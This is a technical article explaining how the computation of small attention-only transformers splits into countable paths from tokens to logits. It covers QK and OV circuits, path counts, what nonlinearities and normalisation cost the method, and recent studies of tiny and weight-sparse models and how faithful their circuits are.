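# Tracing every information path in tiny transformers, and what such models can and cannot show

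## What a path through a transformer is, and why anyone would list them all

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and scores every fragment in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It is the standard design for large language models. The biggest of these have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can follow the whole computation from prompt to prediction. Tiny transformers, with a few thousand to a few million parameters and usually one or two layers, are easier to analyze. If the model is simple enough, a researcher can rewrite its arithmetic as a sum in which each term is one path, meaning a route from an input fragment to an output score. If the model is also small enough, the researcher can list every path and measure its contribution.

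This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover from a network's weights the algorithm that the network runs.

### One sentence through one layer

Most English speakers would finish the sentence "Keep that in" with "mind". To process this text with a transformer, a tokenizer first splits it into three tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the standard account of what happens next. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from its embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It also needs some encoding of position, since word order matters.

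Each vector is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at that position. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Layers only add to the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. At the position of "in", a head multiplies the stream by one learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the streams at "Keep", "that" and "in" by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query, gives three scores. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head takes the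 sum of the three values weighted this way, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "in". A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so "in" cannot affect what happens at "Keep".

An attention head does two separable jobs. Its query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. Its value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines how the tokens the head reads affect the output. Most transformers run several heads in parallel in each layer.

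An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward layer) usually comes after the heads. It works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector of hidden units, then applies a nonlinear function to each unit, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions and the MLP layer had 2,048 hidden units.

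At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at "in" into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. If the next word in the training text is "mind", the loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "mind". The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 0.11 if it was 90%. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the average loss. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so anyone can repeat a run exactly or change only its randomness. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models on one task, each with a different seed, and could then check that the mechanism they had found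 in one was present in the rest. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Experimenters can compare a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour formed, which they can't learn from the finished model alone.

### How one sum becomes separate paths

Leave the MLP layer out for the moment and suppose the model has a single head. The final stream at "in" is then the embedding of "in" plus whatever the head wrote there, and what the head wrote is itself a weighted sum over three tokens. In attention-only models, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) puts it, the residual stream is strictly a linear combination of the initial embeddings and the outputs of the heads. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each part and adding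 up afterwards. So every logit splits into four parts. The numbers here are invented:

| Path ending at "in" | Attention weight | Adds to "mind" | Adds to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in", straight to the output | none | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "Keep", through the head | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| "that", through the head | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| "in", through the head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Logit (total) | | 4.0 | 2.9 |

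The 3.5 in the second row is the attention weight, 0.7, times the 5 points that reading "Keep" would add at full weight. The QK circuit determines the attention weight, and the OV circuit determines the 5 points. A lead of 1.1 in the logits makes "mind" about three times as probable as "the". If the "Keep" row were removed and the others left unchanged, "the" would be eleven times as probable as "mind", so the path from "Keep" decides the prediction in this made-up model.

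The phrase "keep … in mind" comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), where it illustrates what a head in a one-layer model can learn. The first row of the table is what they call the direct path. It carries no information between positions, so it can only express which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

The table also shows why a complete list is worth more than a list of the interesting paths. Its rows add up to the logits with nothing left over. A researcher who had found only the "Keep" row would have a plausible story and no way of knowing whether some other row cancelled it, or whether several hundred small rows together outweighed it. Elhage and colleagues had this worry about a two-layer model of their own. The routes that ran through two heads in succession looked unimportant one at a time, and they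 ran a separate experiment to see whether those routes mattered in aggregate. (They mattered little.)

The attention pattern is the first limit on additivity. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 come from a softmax, which is not linear, so the table is a sum only if we hold the weights fixed at their values for this sentence. Changing "Keep" to another word may change all three.

MLP layers are a more serious obstacle. Suppose two paths bring 3 and −2 to a hidden unit with a ReLU. The unit receives 1 and outputs 1. Taken separately, the two paths would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to divide the unit's output between the two paths. In a one-layer model, a researcher can still split the input to each unit by path and calculate each unit's effect on the logits, since both steps are linear. But the ReLU between them is not, which is why the cleanest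 work on paths uses attention-only models.

Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply each time a component takes input from the stream, is a milder problem. It centres the vector and divides it by its spread. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a common factor that scales all the paths through that point. This makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Work on full-size models usually accepts some error. For example, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies the same additive split to models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 families, calls it an approximation and tests it empirically.

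A second layer adds more paths. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) divides the paths through a simplified two-layer, attention-only model into the direct path, paths through one head and paths through two heads. With 12 heads in each layer, a typical number in the models of Elhage and colleagues, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths from embedding to logits. This count excludes the ways a first-layer head can change which positions a second-layer head attends to.

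### Three things "fully traceable" can mean

"Fully traceable" may mean that a researcher can list all of a model's paths, test it on all possible inputs, or read all its weights. For path analysis, the first sense matters: the model is small and simple enough that a researcher can list and measure every path. The three senses are easy to confuse because very small models often seem to satisfy them all.

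The one-layer, attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues have a short, complete list of paths. A model with 12 heads has 13 paths, the direct path and one through each head. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the models accept 2,048 of them at a time, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 9,600 digits, far too many to test. The paths themselves are also too much to take in, because multiplying out the OV circuit of a single head gives a table of about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues asked themselves whether they "fully understood" such a model, and answered that they understood it as one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but there is still far too much of it to hold in one's head.

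When a task is small, a model can be tested on every input. The models that Gross and colleagues trained receive four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴ such inputs, or about 16.8 million, and running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy (99.92% on average over the 151 models). This test looks only at inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show that the models work by putting far more attention weight on larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues learned that by splitting the model into its QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. The split also let them prove that accuracy was at least about 95.3% on average, using roughly four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive test. That bound is lower than the measured accuracy, so knowing the paths did not replace the test. Exhaustive testing also doesn't guarantee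 that a causal claim is correct. Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, tested models of 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on every query in worlds of 128 and 256 states, and later withdrew the explanation first given for one of the main results.

The extreme examples of transformers small enough to read weight by weight are on a leaderboard that the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. In April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand had 10. Testing all 10²⁰ pairs of numbers would take about 3,000 years at a billion sums a second, and the leaderboard tests each model on 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases. The 62-parameter model also contains a gated MLP layer, so its weights do not multiply out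 into a plain sum of end-to-end paths, even though all of them can be read.

Being able to see a model's weights does not guarantee being able to explain it. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter recurrent network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, but got stuck after working out what several of its 16 hidden units compute. Their standard is strict, since an explanation must let them estimate the model's accuracy by deduction from its structure, without running it on samples. By the looser standards common in the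 field, the same partial account might well have counted as understanding the network.

### Where the approach came from

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published their framework in December 2021. They credited earlier work by Dong and colleagues with deriving the same path structure and did not claim the mathematics as new. Their contribution was to use it for reverse engineering. They did so because developers of large language models kept discovering capabilities and faults in them long after training, and an account of the mechanism might explain such problems or even warn of them.

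GPT-3, the best-known large model of the time, had 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Elhage and colleagues thought it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work up, hoping to find patterns that would recur in bigger ones. So they used at most two layers and removed the MLP layers. They said they did this partly because attention heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier work on vision networks and were easier to study in isolation, and partly because they had had much less success with MLP layers. They called the omission a major weakness, with good reason, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

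ARC has a somewhat different reason for studying small models. Its researchers think the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. They argue that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters should probably become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

Neither argument establishes what a complete list of paths is useful for. One question is how much of the tiny model's behaviour, and of the training that produced it, the list explains. The other is what people can conclude from the list about models many thousands of times larger, whose paths nobody can list.

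## Choosing or building a model small enough to trace

Each extra layer multiplies the number of paths through a transformer, so a researcher who wants to measure every path has to design the model to keep that number manageable. Some simplifications barely affect what the model can do, but others remove whole kinds of behaviour, and the researcher may end up tracing every path in a model that does very little.

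### How fast the list grows

In an attention-only model with L layers of H heads each, a path from the embedding to the logits can skip each layer by staying in the residual stream or pass through one of its H heads. These 1 + H options are independent across layers, so the model has (1 + H)ᴸ component paths. One layer of 4 heads gives 5 paths, and two layers of 12 heads give 13², the 169 paths counted earlier. Twelve layers of 12 heads, the attention layout of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³. A program that measured a million paths a second would need about nine months to measure them all. Ignoring the long paths may not be safe, since 38% of all paths pass through a head in all twelve layers. Elhage and colleagues found chains of heads unimportant in their two-layer model, but suspected that they matter more in larger models.

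This count treats a head as one option, whichever token it reads. The table for "Keep that in" was finer and gave each token its own row. To count that way in a two-layer model, consider every route that ends at the last of n positions:

- One route is direct. It starts from the last token's own embedding and passes through no head.
- A route through one head can start at any of the n positions and use any of the 2H heads, which gives 2nH routes.
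- A route through two heads goes from position i to position j in the first layer, and from j to the last position in the second. Heads can't read later positions, so i is at most j, and there are n(n + 1)/2 such pairs. With H heads to choose from in each layer, this gives H²n(n + 1)/2 routes.

The total number of routes is 1 + 2nH + H²n(n + 1)/2. For four tokens and one head per layer, there are 19, few enough to list on one page. For 1,024 tokens and 12 heads per layer, there are 75,595,777, nearly all of which pass through two heads. A single layer of 12 heads would give 12,289.

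Both formulas take the attention patterns as given. In the second layer, each attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which both come from a stream with 1 + H parts, so each score splits into (1 + H)² terms. With 12 heads per layer, that is 169 terms for each second-layer head and 2,028 for the whole layer. These terms let a first-layer head change where a second-layer head attends.

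### Three models from 2026

Researchers have used models of very different sizes. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used 4,051 parameters to study one kind of inference. Ootani's models of finite worlds are about twice that size. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) needed 2.9 million parameters to model ordinary text.

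| Study | Parameters | Training data | What the small size allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadpour and Franke | 4,051 | Shuffled triplets from 18 symbols and a delimiter | 45 training runs, each compared with exact probabilities |
| Ootani | 6,000 to 10,000 | Worlds of 128 and 256 states | A test on every query |
| Turner and colleagues | 2.9 million | English text and code | A separate number for every direct connection, about 331 million in all |

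The task in Mohammadpour and Franke's study uses triplets of symbols, with one symbol for a "parent" variable and one for each of two "children". The parent is plus or minus with equal chance, and each child has the same value as the parent with probability p. There are three contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each context has its own six symbols. The three symbols of a triplet appear in random order, so the model often has to predict the parent after seeing one or both children.

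Bayes' rule gives the right answer. One child shifts the log-odds of the parent's value by λ = log(p/(1 − p)). Two children that agree shift them by 2λ, and two that disagree leave them at zero. Each model has one context in which it was never trained to predict the parent after both children, so a good prediction there has to come from what it learned in the other contexts.

### What each simplification costs

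A model with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one. One attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the score of a third, as "keep" and "in" raise "mind". Composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, needs at least two layers. A one-layer model therefore can't have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. An induction head has to match a key that carries information about the token before the key's position, and a head in an earlier layer usually writes that information. So a study of how models continue repeated phrases needs two layers, which means a much longer list of paths to trace.

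An extra attention layer can also go unused. In all 45 of Mohammadpour and Franke's models, only one of the two attention layers contributed. It was the first layer in 31 models and the second in 14, so the extra layer made the models harder to compare for no visible benefit.

A model with fewer heads has fewer paths to trace, but each head has to do more. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its QK circuit has to make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit has to make attending to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". As Elhage and colleagues point out, the head must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Two heads could avoid this by handling one phrase each. Turner and colleagues think each of the four heads in their model probably does several unrelated things.

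Leaving out the MLP layer simplifies the analysis more than anything else, because its nonlinear function prevents an exact split into paths. If that function is ReLU, a researcher can partly solve the problem by recording which hidden units are on for one input and holding that pattern fixed, as with the attention weights. Each unit then either passes its input on unchanged or blocks it, so the expansion works again, with every unit as one more option. By this count, a one-layer model with 4 heads and 1,024 hidden units, the layout that Turner and colleagues chose, has 5 × 1,025 = 5,125 component paths. But the on/off pattern changes from input to input, so the sum over these paths describes the model's response to one text, not the model in general. GELU, the smoother function used in Mohammadpour and Franke's models and many others, has no clean on and off states to hold fixed.

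Turner and colleagues instead replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which they trained to reproduce the layer's output using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Their transcoder has 4,096 units, which tend to be easier to interpret than the MLP's original 1,024. It doesn't match the MLP exactly, so their expansion reproduces the model only up to an error term. A model without an MLP needs no transcoder, but it loses most of its ability to respond to a combination of tokens with more than the sum of its responses to each.

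Layer normalisation also spoils the expansion, because the spread it divides by depends on all the contributions at once, so removing one path rescales all the others. Elhage and colleagues treat the spread as a common factor, but Mohammadpour and Franke found a case where doing so would have hidden part of the algorithm.

In their models, the attention layer roughly averages the symbols it has read, so two children that both point to plus push the stream no further towards plus than one does. Yet the models' log-odds do rise after a second agreeing child, mostly because of the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its spread. The vectors that mark the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. This part of the stream therefore gets shorter when a second symbol arrives, which reduces the spread and makes the same evidence count for more.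 In the context with held-out cases, the shrinkage was only 67% of its usual size and the log-odds fell short of 2λ, which fits this explanation. Someone who had treated the spread as a nuisance would have found which paths carry the direction of the evidence, but not how the amount of evidence affects the log-odds.

Mohammadpour and Franke also tested the account by pushing the stream along the direction that encodes the evidence and recording the predictions for the parent and the unseen child. Bayes' rule connects the two predictions. If the parent is plus with probability 0.8 and p is 0.9, the child should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The child's prediction moved with the parent's approximately in line with this rule. The same push also changed the parent's log-odds more after two children, by about the factor that the normalisation predicts.

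Turner and colleagues left out normalisation, so each of their paths is a fixed product of matrices. This mainly makes training harder, because normalisation keeps activations and gradients within a workable range. To compensate, they rescaled the weights and clipped the gradients. Elhage and colleagues suggested batch normalisation as a compromise, which may deserve more attention than it has had. It uses fixed averages once training is over, so it can be folded completely into the neighbouring weights.

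A model loses little without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. It can imitate them if one dimension of the residual stream always equals one, and in an attention-only model they mostly amount to a constant added to each logit. Turner and colleagues used no biases in their transformer.

The position encoding determines whether positions appear in the list as inputs. Turner and colleagues add a fixed position vector to each embedding, so their expansion starts from 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions). Elhage and colleagues add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys. Position can then affect where a head attends, but position vectors are never added to the residual stream, so the OV tables contain only tokens. This rules out algorithms in which heads pass positions to each other as addresses, including a second way to build an induction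 head.

A head's expanded OV table has one entry for each pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens reduces the 2.5 billion entries mentioned earlier to 16.8 million, and Mohammadpour and Franke's 19 tokens reduce them to 361. A large vocabulary also uses more parameters. In the model that Turner and colleagues trained, the embedding and unembedding tables hold 73% of the parameters. But a small vocabulary breaks words into more pieces, so more of the model's predictions are about spelling. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the model predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN".

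Context length enters the two-layer formula as n², so halving it removes about three quarters of the routes, but the model then can't use anything further back. How much that matters depends on the task. Mohammadpour and Franke trained on 240-token sequences of triplets separated by delimiters. Nothing before a delimiter helps with the next triplet, so at most two earlier tokens ever matter.

### Synthetic tasks and natural text

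The strongest reason to invent a task is that the researcher then knows the right answer. Mohammadpour and Franke could tell that their models fell short of 2λ in the held-out cases because they could calculate 2λ. With natural text, nobody knows the true probability of the next word.

An invented task also lets the researcher separate explanations that would otherwise fit the same result. In some earlier experiments, each token depended on the token a fixed number of positions back. An attention head that read from that position would match the process that generated the data whether or not the model represented anything about causes. Mohammadpour and Franke shuffled the symbols within each triplet so that the distance was no longer fixed.

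Knowing the correct answer can also bias the experiment. From each training run, the researchers kept the checkpoint whose predictions on a validation set were closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities. This is reasonable for studying how a transformer can carry out such an inference, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often training produces a model that does so, because it selects the point when each model looks most Bayesian.

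When a model is trained on natural text, its paths connect real words, and it can be hard to tell whether a connection is meaningful. Elhage and colleagues found a skip-trigram in which "Israel" and a later "K" raise the score of "nes", which looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. They recommend typing such fragments into a search engine. This problem doesn't arise with a synthetic task, because the analyst only needs to know the task's rules.

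Small models of natural text are also weak. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on about 98 million tokens and stopped while the loss was still falling, at about 3.33, which is equivalent to always giving the correct token a probability of 3.6%. Some of the odd connections in such a model may come from short training, but that can't be the whole explanation if the residual stream is too narrow for everything it has to carry. The synthetic task seems to me the better choice for studying a specific algorithm, but not for studying how language models store many associations at once, because it leaves that out.

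### Training larger models to be traceable

A researcher can also limit the number of connections without keeping the model tiny. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. They started with a dense model and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

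In a dense model, many connections share a narrow residual stream. This sharing creates some useless or harmful links between units, known as interference weights. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. To find the smallest circuit that could perform each task, they froze as many nodes as possible at their average activation and kept the rest, with a target loss of 0.15 (about 86% probability on the correct token). The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution.

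One circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Early in the model, one unit detects an opening quote and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first unit's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the context. This average shrinks as the context gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. I find this better evidence than the small size of the circuits, because the prediction could have failed.

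Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had picked those circuits because they looked simple. To work around the heavy computation, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

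Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they described what the original models did, and found several ways in which they did not:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The pruned model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and it reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.
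- In one circuit for the real task, the head that matters reads equally from all tokens. In the original model the same head reads mainly from the name.
- Some nodes change their meaning. One node separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.
- Circuits can generalise differently from the model they came from. Drori pruned on sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the pronoun had to match the first name. On sentences with two names of the same gender the original model gave the correct pronoun 81% probability on average, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. They had apparently settled on the rule "choose the opposite of the second name", which works only on the sentences used for pruning.

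Normalisation also contributes, because pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number and magnifies whatever remains, so a few nodes that had contributed slightly to the right answer can appear to produce it alone. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Holding them fixed improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller.

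Drori blames the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Drori replaced removed nodes with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. So the criticism does not refute the string-closing circuit, but it does mean that a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to establish what a model computes.

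*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights rather than task circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models from both groups can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Sparsity probably has to be present during training to help this much. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines a vision transformer pruned after training. At 90% sparsity, its circuits had about 9 times fewer weights, but the whole model had shrunk by roughly the same factor, so the circuits made up no smaller a share of the remaining weights.

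Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes the attention heads and leaves the weights dense. In an ordinary head, a value is a list of unbounded numbers that mean little individually. Oskin passes each number through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a detector for one feature. Extra terms in the training loss push the detectors to respond rarely and decisively. The output matrix stays unconstrained. When Oskin instead tied each head's output to the vocabulary, the heads settled on a constant that reproduced the overall frequency of words. In models of 125 million parameters, between 44% and 62% of the value channels became selective detectors, and the models performed about as well as an ordinary model on standard tests. These results come from one seed at one size.

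The sigmoid makes path expansion harder. In the first layer, each value depends on a single token, so a researcher can compute that token's effect exactly. From the second layer on, a head applies the sigmoid to a sum of earlier contributions, and the result no longer splits into one part for each path.

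## Listing the paths and reading each one

Path expansion uses ordinary algebra to multiply out the layers of an attention-only model. This turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. The terms contain tables where researchers can look up how one token affects the score of another.

### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Write tᵢ for the token at position i, as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Let E be the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix. A model with no layers embeds the token and immediately unembeds it:

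logits at i = U E tᵢ

The product U E amounts to a table with one row for each current token and one column for each possible next token. The best training can do is make each row approximate the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow that row's token. If U reversed E, as the name "unembedding" suggests, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

Now add one attention layer. Let aₕ(i, j) be the attention weight that head h at position i gives to position j, and let OVₕ be the product of the head's output and value matrices. The head adds the sum of aₕ(i, j) OVₕ E tⱼ over all positions j up to i. Unembedding the whole stream gives

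logits at i = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) · U OVₕ E tⱼ

The first term is the direct path, and each other term is a path from one token through one head. The matrix U OVₕ E expresses the head's OV circuit in terms of tokens. Its row for a token lists how much the head adds to each logit when it attends fully to that token.

The attention weights come from another table of the same size. Let QKₕ be the product of the head's transposed query matrix and its key matrix, with the usual division by a square root folded in. The score between positions i and j is

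sₕ(i, j) = (E tᵢ)ᵀ QKₕ (E tⱼ)

The QK circuit in tokens is therefore Eᵀ QKₕ E, with a row for each current token and a column for each token the head might read. Its entries are attention scores, which softmax turns into attention weights. Multiplying out the matrices gives every entry a meaning in terms of tokens, but nobody would run a model in this form because the resulting matrices are far larger than the originals.

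The score formula leaves out position. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. As *RoVE* (2026) explains, the attention pattern then depends on both the distance between two tokens and their content, while the OV circuit remains one fixed matrix. So a token two places back and the same token twenty places back add the same row at different strengths.

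### A worked example with three tokens

In this example with invented numbers, a one-head model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and receives the input "A B". The direct-path row for B is (0.2, 0, 1.0), in the order A, B, C, so without the head the model would predict C. At B, the head gives 0.8 of its attention to A and 0.2 to B. The head's OV row is (3, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B.

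| Path ending at "B" | Attention | Adds to A | Adds to B | Adds to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, straight to the output | none | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, through the head | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, through the head | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Logit (total) | | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Exponentiating the logits gives about 13.5, 1.2 and 2.7, so A gets about 77% of the probability. Without the path from A, the logits are (0.2, 0.2, 1.0), so A's probability falls to about 24% and C becomes the most likely, with 53%.

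Deleting the token A from the input changes the attention weights, which removing a path leaves fixed. B would be the only position left and would receive all of the head's attention, so its path would add 1.0 to the logit of B instead of 0.2. The probability of A would be about 18%.

### How one token changes another token's path

Suppose the attention weights 0.8 and 0.2 came from exponentiated scores of 4 and 1. Now suppose the input is "C A B", where C has an exponentiated score of 5 and an OV row of zeros. The scores total 10, so the head gives 0.5 of its attention to C, 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B. The path from A adds 1.2 instead of 2.4, and the probability of A falls from 77% to 51%, even though none of the learned weights on that path have changed. A list of the paths for "C A B" would correctly give C's contribution through the head as zero, but someone who read only that row would wrongly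 conclude that C had no effect on the prediction.

Trained heads do something similar. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head sometimes attends to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches the pattern it responds to, and that the value vectors at those tokens are small. They made their plots more informative by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector. But this would erase C from a plot of the example, even though C halved the effect of A. With an exponentiated score of 495 instead of 5, C would leave A with 0.8% of the attention and effectively switch the head off.

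The standard way to get a clean sum is to freeze the attention patterns by running the model twice on the same input. The first run records every head's pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so a researcher can scale or remove one path without affecting any other.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves their weights unexplained. The frozen expansions of "A B" and "C A B" are both exact, but neither explains why A counts for half as much in the second. Dong and colleagues made the same distinction in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021). Paths can interact through the attention patterns, which all depend on the input, but each path acts on an individual token's vector independently of the others.

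The QK table gives part of the reason, but its entries are meaningful only relative to others in the same row, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. A score of 3 may be the highest in one row and the lowest in another.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

A researcher can find the skip-trigrams in a one-layer model by picking a source token, then looking up which current tokens give it the highest scores in the QK table and which next tokens its OV row raises most. Elhage and colleagues searched their models for large entries in both tables. They found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, which means that a token raises its own score at later positions where it would plausibly come next. For example, an earlier "lambda" raises the score of "lambda" after the characters that open a LaTeX command.

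Some copying makes sense only if you know how the tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is one token with a space in front, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can attend back to the single-token name and raise the score of "alph".

Elhage and colleagues summarized the OV table, which has billions of entries, by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the mixture raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix would have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but by this measure 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying to a significant degree. The calculation takes little compute, because a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which can be found from a 64-by-64 matrix.

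A head's table can have only positive eigenvalues even if the head doesn't copy every token. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but reading the first token lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof, that a head copies on average.

The "keep … in bay" error from the previous section is easy to see in numbers. Let "in" and "at" each give half of their attention to "keep", and let the OV row for "keep" add 4 to "mind" and 4 to "bay". The head's contribution is a product of the two numbers:

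| Current token, after an earlier "keep" | Adds to "mind" | Adds to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| "at" | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

To match English, the table should have high scores only on the diagonal, for "in mind" and "at bay". A single head cannot produce this pattern, whatever its attention weights and OV entries, because both rows are multiples of the same OV row.

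The direct path can offset the error, though. If its row for "in" lowers the score of "bay" by 2 points, and its row for "at" does the same to "mind", the total scores are right when "keep" came earlier. This also makes "in bay" and "at mind" less likely in every other text, but does little harm because both are rare. So an odd entry in one head's table doesn't necessarily mean the model makes the corresponding mistake. Elhage and colleagues often found such entries, but did not measure how much they hurt the models' performance.

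The example with C also shows that the description of a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams can't be taken too literally. The skip-trigram in which A and a later B raise the score of A added 2.4 points in one text and 1.2 in the other. The tables determine the strength of each skip-trigram only when the competing tokens are known.

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A head in the second layer takes its input from a stream that already contains the first layer's output. With one head in each layer, multiplying out gives four kinds of term in the logits at position i:

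| Term | Route |
|---|---|
| U E tᵢ | Direct path |
| Σⱼ a₁(i, j) · U OV₁ E tⱼ | Through the first-layer head only |
| Σⱼ a₂(i, j) · U OV₂ E tⱼ | Through the second-layer head only |
| Σⱼ [Σₖ a₂(i, k) a₁(k, j)] · U OV₂ OV₁ E tⱼ | From j to k through the first-layer head, then from k to i through the second |

With more heads, the single-head terms appear once for each head and the last term once for each pair of heads, which gives the path counts in the previous section.

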